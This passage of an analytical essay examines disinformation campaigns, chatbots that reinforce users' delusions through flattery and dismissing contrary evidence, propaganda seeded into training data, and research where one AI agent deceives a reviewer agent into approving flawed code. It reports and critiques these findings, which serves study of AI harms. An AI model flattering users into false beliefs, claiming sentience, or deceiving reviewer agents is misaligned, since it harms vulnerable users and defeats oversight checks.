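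It is also unclear whose ability to correct beliefs the posts would damage. Few of them needed to say anything false, except about who had written them. The government leaves a great deal of criticism online and mainly suppresses discussion that could bring people onto the streets. A woman in Zhanggong may therefore learn that a local official is corrupt without learning that thousands of her neighbours are angry enough to act. Each person's belief about the official can be accurate while the public remains unable to correct his conduct.

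Knowing that fabricated posts existed also led users to discount genuine people. They accused a well-known economist, a comedian, a lawyer and a blogger who criticised the government, none of whom was likely to be working for it. The posts they suspected were mostly argumentative, but the posts that were actually fabricated hardly ever were, so users had little reason to suspect the cheerleading posts.

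### Flooding the zone with real events

Politicians can overwhelm the public with real events. The phrase "flood the zone" comes from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. In 2018 he called the media the real opposition and said that flooding the zone was the way to deal with them. Trump signed 55 executive orders in the first 20 days of his second presidency. A reporter who needed three days to examine each order would have got through six or seven in that time.

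People sometimes use the phrase for the Russian firehose too, but the two work differently. Executive orders are real, and the public needs to know about them. The reporter runs out of time, so nobody has to deceive her or discredit her sources. She can catch up later, but by then some of the orders may have had effects that are hard to undo.

A government that won an election is entitled to act quickly, and its opponents will find the pace unreasonable. Acting quickly is like the landlord sending his tenant 40,000 pages only if the politician chose the pace to stop people from examining what he did. That motive is hard to prove. Bannon's remark is some evidence of what Bannon wanted, but a president who was just in a hurry could have issued the same 55 orders.

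### What AI changes

King and colleagues found no sign that software had written the Chinese posts. At the writing speed of the elite debaters who competed against AI models, roughly 6,000 people working full time could write 448 million posts of about 50 words in a year. A large state can easily find 6,000 people, so a shortage of text probably never limited such campaigns. AI makes a bigger difference to a political party, company or small group of enthusiasts that could never have hired so many people.

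But more text doesn't bring more readers. The Zhanggong accounts that existed almost solely for propaganda had ten followers or fewer. Studies from before AI-written text was common also show that output is a poor guide to reach. *Fake News and Democracy* (Reglitz 2022) reviews these studies. In one, 1% of the Twitter users studied accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 US election. In another, 15% of Americans recalled seeing false stories from that election, and 8% both recalled and believed them.

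A report that an AI wrote a million posts therefore says little about how many people read them, and even less about how many changed their minds. AI could plausibly add more by talking with people than by posting at them, though the persuasion trials suggest that this works much better on people who have agreed to discuss the subject. (Propagandists can also write for chatbots to absorb, and so reach people who never see the original posts.)

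Synthetic video can harm people even when nobody believes it. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Regina Rini and Leah Cohen (2022) imagine an obscene fake video of a politician. Most viewers suspect that it is false, but journalists keep alluding to it until the politician has to call a press conference and deny it. Rini and Cohen argue that forcing someone to speak like this wrongs her as a speaker, even if everyone accepts her denial. More speculatively, they describe "panoptic gaslighting", in which many fabrications about a person's own life undermine her memory and sense of who she is. In *Gaslight*, Gregory had to dim the lights and hide a watch to do this to Paula, whereas someone with good software could fake recordings of conversations that the victim is sure never took place.

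A video doesn't have to be sophisticated to do harm. In 2016 somebody cut one word from a recording of the governor of Jakarta, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, so that he seemed to criticise the Koran itself. He lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy. The edit worked because it fitted a dispute that was already bitter. In 2018 a Belgian party released a deepfake of Donald Trump in which the lips were visibly out of sync and the speaker admitted at the end that the video was fake. Some commenters apparently missed this, but the video had no comparable consequences.

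The speed of a false report can matter more than its realism. The introduction to *The Ethics of Cognitive Security* (Buzzell 2023), written in October 2023, describes how reports of an Israeli attack on a hospital in Gaza led to protests, violence and a cancelled summit within hours. It was still unclear what had happened when Buzzell wrote, but he saw strong evidence that disinformation had distorted the story. Fact-checkers and moderators couldn't keep up, and when better evidence arrived days later, many people rejected it because they distrusted its sources. If he is right, the people who had spread that distrust beforehand did more lasting damage than whoever spread the first false report.

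### How a campaign wrongs a public

The reasons against deceiving Anna or Ruth are hard to apply to a campaign that reaches ten million people, because most of them won't believe it and perhaps nobody can identify a single person who made a worse decision as a result. But suppose the campaign only makes each of them spend two extra minutes a week checking what they read. Each person loses less than two hours a year, a trivial amount, but together they lose about 17 million hours. Similarly, a thief who takes a penny from each of ten million bank accounts has stolen £100,000, even if no customer misses the penny.

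The campaigner doesn't gain the hours that others lose, so he is more like a factory owner who pollutes a river. Buzzell argues that people depend on their information environment much as they depend on the natural one, and that this gives the public a shared interest in keeping it healthy. This explains how a campaign can wrong people who never believed it. They relied on being able to trust a report within reason, and now they have to check it.

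People can also be harmed by doubts they don't share. Judge Kessler ordered the tobacco companies to correct the record on secondhand smoke, among other subjects. A waiter who had never doubted that the smoke was dangerous still had to breathe it while customers and legislators doubted the danger. He could correct his own beliefs, but he couldn't protect himself without the help of people the companies had misled.

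Reglitz thinks this dependence makes fake news a threat to democracy even if hardly anyone believes it. Citizens live under laws that other citizens vote for, so they need some trust in each other's judgment. In a 2016 survey, 88% of Americans were worried that fake news had confused the public, while 84% were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise it themselves. In a later survey, 54% said that fake news had reduced their confidence in one another. Reglitz argues that people who think their neighbours have believed falsehoods will stop respecting the laws those neighbours vote for. They may also start lying themselves, because they expect lies from the other side.

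Reglitz argues that ordinary political disagreement does not have the same effect, even though each side thinks the other is wrong about important facts, because people can disagree about free trade or abortion without thinking their opponents incompetent. But nobody can reasonably believe that leading politicians run a worldwide ring of paedophiles, so a person who suspects her neighbour of believing this has a reason to doubt his judgment altogether.

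This reply works, but it raises an awkward question for Reglitz about who is to blame. He says himself that people overestimate how many of their fellow citizens fake news has fooled, so a journalist who exaggerates the problem could cause the same loss of trust without publishing anything he thinks is false. Part of the damage should also be easy to repair. If only 8% of people believed the stories, telling everyone so would give them a reason to trust their neighbours more, provided they still believed whoever told them.

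### May a state suppress a flood?

Many people who care about free speech deny that governments are entitled to stop a flood of falsehoods, even if it wrongs the public. Buzzell sets out their worries, though he doesn't share all of them. Liberal democracies assume that nobody knows in advance which information is valuable or which views are correct, and they rely on free inquiry to find out. Officials who removed "noise" would have to decide what counts as noise, and hostile campaigns are often hard to tell apart from honest scepticism and ordinary disagreement. Some philosophers add that it is paternalistic for a state to protect adults from bad arguments.

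The Chinese case strengthens the objection. The government that fabricated the posts also runs the censors, and it justifies both in the name of stability. A power to suppress flooding would be most dangerous if held by those most able to flood. Suppression can also do the damage it is meant to prevent, since a censor who removes a true report cuts off evidence that someone needed.

A defender of regulation can reply that the objection applies mainly to removing messages for their content, and that there are other ways to respond to a flood of falsehoods. Buzzell largely rejects the charge of paternalism, but he too prefers addressing root causes to filtering out bad content, even if this sometimes means interfering more deeply in media systems. Meyer and Choo recommend supporting independent research where companies sow doubt, and forcing companies to open their records where they hide evidence.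 Judge Kessler's order made the tobacco companies publish corrections, after a trial in which they could defend themselves, and it didn't stop anyone from expressing an opinion about smoking. These measures give people more evidence, although the corrections came far too late for many smokers.

A state could also forbid anyone to secretly run hundreds of accounts under invented names. Moderators could enforce this rule without deciding whether any post was true. It would be hard to argue that free speech protects the Zhanggong office when it pretends to be hundreds of citizens, since this makes it harder for real citizens to be heard. But somebody would have to check who was behind each account, and a dissident who writes under a false name has good reason to fear a government that can do that.

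## Chatbots that entrench false beliefs without intent

Unlike the tobacco companies and the Zhanggong propaganda office, which set out to influence what people believed, chatbot developers mostly seem to want people to like their products. Yet some users have come to believe, after months of conversation with a chatbot, that they had invented faster-than-light travel or brought a machine to life. Nobody appears to have planned these beliefs. If the chatbots did something to these users like what Victor did to Ruth, it is hard to say who wronged them, or whether anyone did.

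Journalists often call such cases "AI psychosis", but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that this is not a recognised diagnosis.

 

Most of the people concerned have delusions without hallucinations or disordered thought, and their conversations usually began with ordinary everyday questions.

### Logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies the conversations of 19 people who had become deluded while using a chatbot. It quotes the American psychiatric manual's definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". By that definition, a deluded person has lost the ability to correct at least one belief.

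The researchers collected the logs between September 2025 and January 2026. Some came through a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and others through the Human Line Project, a support group. Journalists referred a few participants. The logs contain 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o. One user came to think they had found a way to see into the future, and the chatbot flattered them when they decided to notify space agencies. Another, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious machines, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

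After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots did. A language model then scored how well each code fitted every message, given the three messages before it. To check the model, people judged 20 messages for each code without seeing the model's scores.

| What the language model looked for | Share of messages | Flagged messages in the check that people confirmed |
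| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

The first figure is probably much too high. If people would confirm only 4 in 13 of the flagged messages across all the logs, the true share would be nearer 12%, though 13 messages are too few for a good estimate. The figure for sentience is more reliable. Even so, the chatbots often flattered users. One told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP".

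The study can't show how often chatbot use leads to delusions, because the researchers kept only logs that contained delusions. They also didn't compare these logs with those of people who stayed well, whose chatbots may have flattered them just as much. Two participants supplied nearly half of the messages, so percentages of all messages reflect those two more than any other participant. The sample also leaves out most people who are still deluded, since people who think they have made a great discovery are unlikely to volunteer for a study of harm.

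The most important code for judging whether chatbots damage people's ability to correct their beliefs was dismissing contrary evidence. One user showed the chatbot articles and reports from acquaintances that contradicted what it had been telling them about conscious AI. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something others had worked hard to suppress. This is source discrediting, which Victor also used on Ruth. But the researchers found this code hard to apply, and their language model tended to flag messages that didn't mention any contrary evidence. So the logs show that chatbots sometimes dismiss contrary evidence, but they can't be used to tell how often.

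### Whether the chatbot leads or follows

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that the chatbots influenced these users and didn't merely echo them. It compared two statistical models on nearly the same set of logs, in which chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A model in which influence ran both ways fitted the logs much better than one in which users influenced chatbots but chatbots didn't influence users. This weakens the objection that these users would have become deluded anyway, just as people had delusions about radio and television.

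A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect, roughly tripling, on average, the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. This makes sense because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own mistakes.

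This is good evidence against mere echoing, but not proof. If a conversation turns to telepathy, both sides will probably say strange things for a while, even if neither persuades the other. An experiment could separate these explanations, but Mehta and colleagues rule it out as unethical because researchers would have to try to make people deluded.

Reports from users and their families also suggest that the role of chatbots in delusions varies. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 such reports, 102 of which clearly described delusions. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. In the other 52, the chatbot may have done so but the report left it out, or it may have had little to do with the delusion.

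Some newer chatbots do better in the same conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 users and had chatbots write the next reply in each. In the excerpts that tested for delusional behaviour, such as claiming to be conscious, the original chatbots had shown it in 86.2% of replies, and GPT-5.4 showed it in 15.6%. However, the study chose these excerpts because the original replies were bad. When GPT-4o, which had written most of those replies, answered again, its rate was only 50.3%. The fall from about 50% to about 16% is a fairer measure of progress, and it is still large. Other models did worse than GPT-5.4, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.1%.

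Chatbots still do worse in long conversations. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages in front of an excerpt, the rate at which a model failed to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A safety test made up of single, separate questions would miss this increase.

### How common distorted beliefs are

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, estimated how often such conversations happen in ordinary use. They used AI models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

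The models rated "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs, as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They also found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%, or about one in 2,100. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still expressed belief rather than regret, at least within the same conversation.

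These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day. The number of people affected is harder to estimate, because one person may have hundreds of such conversations. The rates are also uncertain. The severe category includes replies that give fabricated information, so not every severe case involves anything like a delusion. The AI ratings fell within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but a model that often rated moderate cases as severe could still reach that figure. However, Sharma and colleagues think 0.048% is an underestimate, because many people who act on a false belief never tell the chatbot.

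The usual cause was agreement with what the user already suspected, and outright invention was rare. In one group of conversations, users asked whether they were being watched, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". Some of these users came to treat everything as evidence of a plot. Ruth never made this mistake in reasoning. If a neighbour's greeting makes it more likely that he is spying, his failure to greet must make it less likely. Someone who takes both as signs of spying has made her belief impossible to correct, even if she trusts her neighbours' word on everything else.

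But Sharma and colleagues count false beliefs and don't measure damage to people's ability to correct them. They say explicitly that their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities. Their figures could include a user who believed something false on Monday and dropped it on Tuesday after talking to her sister.

### What eight states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged users to trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports Arizona's claim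 that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends. If so, some teenagers may not have talked to people who could have corrected what ChatGPT told them.

These allegations are unproven. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards. Fortune adds that all the incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

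If OpenAI's staff knowingly misled customers about safety, that was ordinary deception by people. The claim about ChatGPT's design is different, because OpenAI could have meant to win users' trust and lengthen their conversations without intending anyone to believe anything false.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Developers can make a chatbot agreeable without intending to. They commonly have people rate its replies, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, judgments or actions.

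Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot every evening whether her bank is cheating her. People like her approve of "You're right to be suspicious" 70% of the time and of "That letter looks genuine" 50% of the time. Training on approval will make the first reply more common, even though nobody intends Ruth to distrust her bank. After a year of these replies, she throws away a real reminder to pay her electricity bill because she thinks it is a fraud.

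One participant in the chat-log study suspected that a chatbot had lied to them, but excused it by suggesting that "you didn't know you were lying". That is a good excuse on the usual definitions of lying and deception. Whether manipulation requires intent is more controversial, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four answers.

The simplest view is that manipulation needs no intention, so the chatbot manipulated Ruth. Kate Manne's example of Joan gives this some support. Joan sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and Manne thinks she is manipulating them into feeling guilty even though she doesn't consciously mean to. But Joan may well want them to feel guilty without admitting it to herself. Marcia Baron also thinks manipulators can be unaware of their intentions, but she still requires that they aim to get someone to do what they want and are reckless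 about how they do it. Without such a requirement, a misprinted timetable could manipulate a traveller. A defender could reply that training kept the chatbot's agreeable replies because of their effect on people, whereas nobody kept the misprint for its effect on travellers. On this view the chatbot is the manipulator, but it can't compensate Ruth, so the company would have to take responsibility, much as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even if he wasn't careless.

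If manipulation requires intent and the chatbot has none, it didn't manipulate Ruth, but somebody may still have wronged her. A drug company that sells an untested pill wrongs the patients who fall ill, even if it hoped they would get better. A developer that never checked what its chatbot told frightened people could be negligent in the same way. A manager who found out that agreeable replies were misleading customers, and kept the replies because those customers stayed, would be more seriously at fault. But if everyone at the company took reasonable care, it is as hard to say that anyone wronged Ruth as it was when Victor was sincere and careful.

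Pepp and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that manipulation in the full sense requires intent but technology can manipulate in a looser sense. Nyholm similarly speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. The compromise lets people compare the chatbot with Victor, and warn others about it, without supposing that it has a mind. But it doesn't establish whom Ruth should blame. People say that a cancer invades the body without holding the cancer responsible. As on the stricter view, anyone answerable to Ruth must be answerable for some other reason, such as negligence.

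Michael Klenk answers that manipulation is a kind of carelessness. A manipulator influences someone without caring whether his method shows her any reason to think or act as he wishes. Training on approval fits this description closely, because it rewards a reply for pleasing Ruth, whether or not the reply gives her a reason to distrust her bank. The description fits even when her suspicion is correct.

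But a chatbot may be no more able to take care than to form intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related view, on which an algorithm is manipulative because its designers didn't take enough care to keep it from manipulating people. The designers are then answerable, and how much they are to blame depends on what they knew and what they did about it. Before anyone had reported delusional spirals, a developer could plausibly say that it hadn't foreseen them, but a developer that has read the studies of 2026 and still doesn't test long conversations no longer has that excuse.

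Carelessness is too broad to define manipulation, since it could also cover dressing up for a job interview. But it explains what went wrong for Ruth better than the other answers do. The developer ran a process that shaped her beliefs without checking whether good evidence could still change them. The developer could have checked, and we can say so without any theory of the chatbot's mind.

Ruth also contributed by asking the same question every evening and approving of the answers she liked. Sharma and colleagues found that users in such conversations typically sought validation and then built on it. But she couldn't see how her approval, and that of thousands of others, had shaped the replies, so her share of the blame seems small unless somebody had warned her.

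### What developers have promised

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its chatbot Claude says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks with. It says Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Claude should also protect users' epistemic autonomy, for example by offering balanced views and encouraging them to think independently. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, says that the company's models should not be sycophantic.

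Anthropic's rule against deception concerns attempts to create false beliefs, so a chatbot that gradually came to agree with Ruth might not break it. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid flattery and express no more confidence than the evidence supports. Ruth's chatbot would break those rules and the rule about her autonomy whatever its intentions, so they matter more than the ban on lying in cases like hers.

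Ruth can't enforce any of these rules, and the companies can rewrite them. A published rule also does nothing unless the model follows it. *DelusionEval*, by Moore and colleagues, found substantial rates of delusion-linked behaviour in every model family it tested, including Claude.

How a developer teaches a model its rules may affect how well the model follows them in long conversations. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested two methods on small models from companies other than Anthropic. They gave some models written instructions to behave safely, and trained small add-ons for others on thousands of invented conversations and stories illustrating Claude's constitution. Both methods helped the models resist requests designed to trick them into giving harmful answers. But when the researchers inserted long stretches of unrelated text before the request, the instructions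 stopped helping and eventually did worse than no instructions. The add-ons kept working, although the versions that protected best also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

If Lowet and Kurzeja's result also holds in delusional conversations, which they didn't test, a developer can't rely on an instruction at the start of a conversation to protect a user thousands of messages later. The longest conversation in the chat logs had 5,067 messages.

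### Legal bans on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act does bind developers. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems when four conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
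3. A person therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition comes close to describing what happened to Ruth. An effect is enough to meet it, even if nobody wanted to distort her behaviour. The first condition is harder to meet because it includes the word "purposefully". The chatbot's developer chose to train it on approval but didn't choose flattery as a technique, so a court would have to decide whether a technique that nobody chose can be purposeful. A separate ban on systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation doesn't include that word.

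The harm condition also leaves a gap, because the Act applies only if harm has happened or is likely. If Ruth's sister reliably pays Ruth's bills and nothing else depends on whom Ruth believes, the Act doesn't protect Ruth, even if she can now learn very little from an honest bank.

Even in a clear case of harm, a regulator would have to show that Ruth would have kept the reminder if she hadn't talked to the chatbot. A log of her conversations might show that the chatbot agreed with her every evening for a year, but not what she would have believed if it hadn't.

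## Falsehoods aimed at AI systems

People lie to chatbots in conversation, propagandists publish falsehoods on websites for them to find, and other AI systems send them false reports. These falsehoods can damage an AI system's ability to correct its beliefs only if it has beliefs.

### Belief as acceptance

In 2023 Francis Ward and colleagues proposed a test of belief based only on behaviour. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, explain that a system passes this test for a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. They call this kind of belief "acceptance". Suppose someone tells a delivery robot that a bridge has collapsed, and the robot takes a longer road. If the robot would have used the bridge after seeing it intact, it accepts that the bridge has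 collapsed. If it would take the longer road whatever it saw, its behaviour doesn't reveal any belief about the bridge.

On Ward's definition, someone deceives a system if they intentionally influence what it does and it believes something false that they don't believe themselves. The robot can be deceived in this sense, but so could a thermostat with a match held under it, so the definition can't settle whether deceiving a system is wrong. The definition also, oddly, excludes the worst kind of damage. If a deceiver made the robot ignore everything it could ever observe about the bridge, the robot would no longer count as having a belief about the bridge, and so couldn't count as deceived about it. A robot that ignores other robots' reports but still responds to its own camera has lost one way of correcting its beliefs, but it still has beliefs and can be deceived.

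### One falsehood and three levels of trust

In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested how much a single falsehood harms an artificial agent. They simulated a mining settlement in which five agents drew water, dug ore and hauled it. The agents were simple programs with fixed rules, not language models. An outside source told all five about a batch of material that had never existed. The versions of the simulation differed only in the agents' attitude to the source, and each version ran three times, for a simulated week each time.

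| Attitude to the source | What happened to the falsehood | Futile actions in each run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | All five agents believed it | 961, 837 and 877 |
| No check on the source | All five agents believed it | 884, 992 and 897 |
| Distrust | The agents rejected it every time | 0, 0 and 0 |

The settlement's central record refused all these futile actions, so the falsehood wasted the agents' effort but never entered the shared history.

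The agents tried hundreds of times because their program gave them no way to learn from a refusal. The falsehood exploited this gap in their ability to correct themselves but didn't create it. In another experiment, where the agents wanted something that was already reserved, the simple agents tried about 41 times per run, while a language model tried one to three times. The model might have given up on the imaginary batch just as quickly, but Marsden and colleagues didn't test this. Distrust also looks better here than it should, because the source had nothing true to offer. The distrusting agents would have rejected honest reports too, as Ruth did.

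Two of their other experiments come closer to damaging an agent's ability to correct its beliefs. In one, they removed the filter that decided which observations an agent kept. The agents' stored beliefs grew from about 800 to 44,000, and the settlement went from accepting about 17 actions a week to accepting 6. The agents also stopped forming any beliefs about the work they had done. Nobody had told them anything false, but they were in the same position as the tenant with 40,000 pages of safety records.

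The other experiment concerned a tribunal that investigated collapses in the mine. One rule made the records show what each warning sign had replaced, so that the tribunal could tell a sudden alarm from an old one. This is higher-order evidence, because it concerns how much weight an alarm deserves. In 107 verdicts on collapses that saboteurs had caused, the tribunal blamed the wrong person or cause 44 times without the rule and 4 times with it. It left 28 collapses unexplained either way, so how often it explained a collapse would not have revealed the extra errors.

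### When one AI system deceives another

Language models are harder to fool than these agents, but other language models can fool them. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent ask another to approve something it should reject, such as code with a security flaw. Telling the first agent to deceive the reviewer raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 points for telling it to persuade and 6 for telling it to coerce. These figures are somewhat inflated because agents given these instructions could keep arguing after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

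The reviewers coped well with threats but much worse with false or unfounded claims. When they rejected a request after a threat, they pointed out the threat 80% of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on their decision. But in the code reviews, the first agent sometimes described how the software would run in practice, which it had no way of knowing, and the reviewer repeated the description as fact.

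Smith and colleagues didn't test whether a deceived reviewer then judged other requests badly, so their results show that it accepted false beliefs, not that its judgment was damaged. But a company uses such a reviewer to catch mistakes. If another agent can persuade it to approve bad code, the company loses a check on its own beliefs about the code, much as regulators lost a check on emissions when Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect the laboratory test.

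### Propaganda written for chatbots

In February 2024 a French government agency exposed a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites, now usually called the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filtered these sites out of its training data, reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the sites, so the network's main aim seems to have been to flood the data that developers use to train language models. Critics call this tactic "LLM grooming".

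In March 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each one to allow for chance, and found that 5% of the answers supported a false claim. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, and that it grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation. They think chatbots mostly cite the network because of "data voids", topics that reliable sources barely cover.

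The 2026 audits disagree almost as much. The think tank Demos checked 3,000 answers from five models for claims made by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test of two models on claims that mainstream news didn't cover. Both repeated the claims in about 70% of answers, though often with a warning. The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), put 6,000 questions about Ukraine to five models.

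| Audit | Answers | Share that supported the propaganda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, 2025 | from ten chatbots | 33% (disputed) |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025 | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | 3,000 | about 17% |
| GDI, 2026 | 256 | 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral, counting only claims stated as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | nearly 90,000 | under 10% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Suppose 95 of every 100 questions concern well-covered topics, on which a chatbot supports propaganda 3% of the time, and the other five concern data voids, where it does so 30% of the time. An audit of all 100 would correctly find a rate of about 4%, and an audit of only those five would correctly find 30%. The lower figure matters more for an ordinary user. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) likewise reports that popular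 chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

Propagandists can still do harm through data voids, because inventing an event creates one. Russian state media announced that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. No mainstream outlet covered the capture because it hadn't happened. When GDI's researchers asked about it, Mistral's model answered that Russia had taken the village. Over eight responses to the same question, it sometimes answered that there was no evidence for the claim, so a user who asked twice might have spotted the problem. Claude attributed the claim to the Russian Defence Ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation.

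Blocking bad sites may not be enough to keep an AI system from agreeing with false claims. Excluding 191 sites kept nearly all of them out of Claude's search results, but its answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before (13 of 34 with the exclusions, 10 without). The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Falsehoods that a model absorbs in training are more worrying than ones it finds by searching. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on invented documents that took a false claim for granted. The models adopted the claim about as firmly whether or not the documents seemed to come from credible sources. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that when someone argued back, models gave up false beliefs induced through their instructions more easily than those induced through training.

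State media can influence models even if nobody wrote it for them. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents in a large public training dataset matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. When they gave a small model extra training on such material, nearly 80% of its Chinese-language answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Commercial chatbots also answered such questions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The training experiment makes it plausible that state media caused this difference, though the comparison between languages doesn't prove it. Much of this material may be one-sided without being false, but a state that also censors its critics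 leaves both models and its citizens with less contrary evidence.

### The people who rely on the system

The simplest reason it is wrong to plant falsehoods in a chatbot is that people will believe what it tells them. A propagandist who invents the capture of Volnoye deceives anyone who asks the chatbot about it, just as pranksters who alter a tourist office's map mislead visitors. Altering the map is wrong even though a map has no beliefs, so this reason applies whether or not the chatbot has any.

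A chatbot's honesty doesn't protect its users from falsehoods aimed at it. *Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes an honest system, which states only what it believes, from an "undeluded" one, whose beliefs are nearly all true. An honest but deluded chatbot will pass on the falsehoods it believes. Asking a second chatbot may not help either, because if both drew on the same fake websites, their agreement isn't independent evidence. People also use chatbots to check what they hear elsewhere, so someone who corrupts many chatbots at once damages other people's ability to correct their beliefs, including beliefs he didn't cause.

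### Trust that later cooperation needs

Developers also have a reason of their own not to deceive the systems they build, because they may later want those systems to believe their offers. Lukas Finnveden makes this argument in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025). Future AI systems may have goals that their developers didn't intend. A developer might want to offer a system something it values, such as computing time, in return for evidence of its real goals or its best effort on a test of its abilities. But the system would have good reason to doubt the offer, because developers control what it sees and remembers and routinely test it in invented situations. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) adds that no law protects AI systems from fraud.

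If 99 of every 100 such offers are fake and a system can't tell which one is genuine, it should give the genuine offer a 1% chance of being real. The system is right to be distrustful, but the developer can no longer convince it that a genuine offer is real.

Finnveden suggests that developers stop testing systems with fake offers of this kind, and that they reserve a special phrase for statements they guarantee to be true. Suppose a system initially gives an offer about a 1% chance of being real. If the phrase accompanied every genuine offer but only one fake offer in 10,000, the system could be 99% confident that an offer with the phrase was real. If one fake offer in ten carried it, the system could be only 9% confident. Forethought's draft therefore requires the company to filter the phrase out of everyone else's messages, log each use and publish a compliance report every three months.

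The system would still have to believe that the policy exists. Forethought admits that a suspicious system could mistake the policy for another part of an experiment, and hopes that years of public discussion would be too hard to fake. The legal scholar Peter Salib favours a stronger guarantee. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* explains that he would let AI systems own property and make contracts, as corporations do, whether or not they are sentient.

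This reason for honesty depends on the prediction that AI systems will someday have goals of their own and keep their side of a bargain. Otherwise, developers lose little by lying to them. But if the prediction is right, a developer that loses their trust over a minor experiment may be wronging the public, whose safety could depend on a deal that no system will trust.

### The case for deceiving AI systems in tests

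Developers need to know how a system will behave when it thinks it could do serious harm unobserved. They can't give it a real chance to do so, and if they tell it the chance is fake, it may behave well only for that reason. Researchers who want to know how easily false claims fool AI reviewers likewise have to fool some of them. Finnveden accepts such tests. He also accepts training models on false information about how to build weapons, and misleading models about the security measures that contain them.

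He replies that developers can get most of the benefit with less deception. They could tell a system that some of what it has learned about weapons or security is false, without saying which parts. The system would then be uncertain but not deceived, like a poker player who knows that opponents bluff. A ban on fake deals would still allow most other tests.

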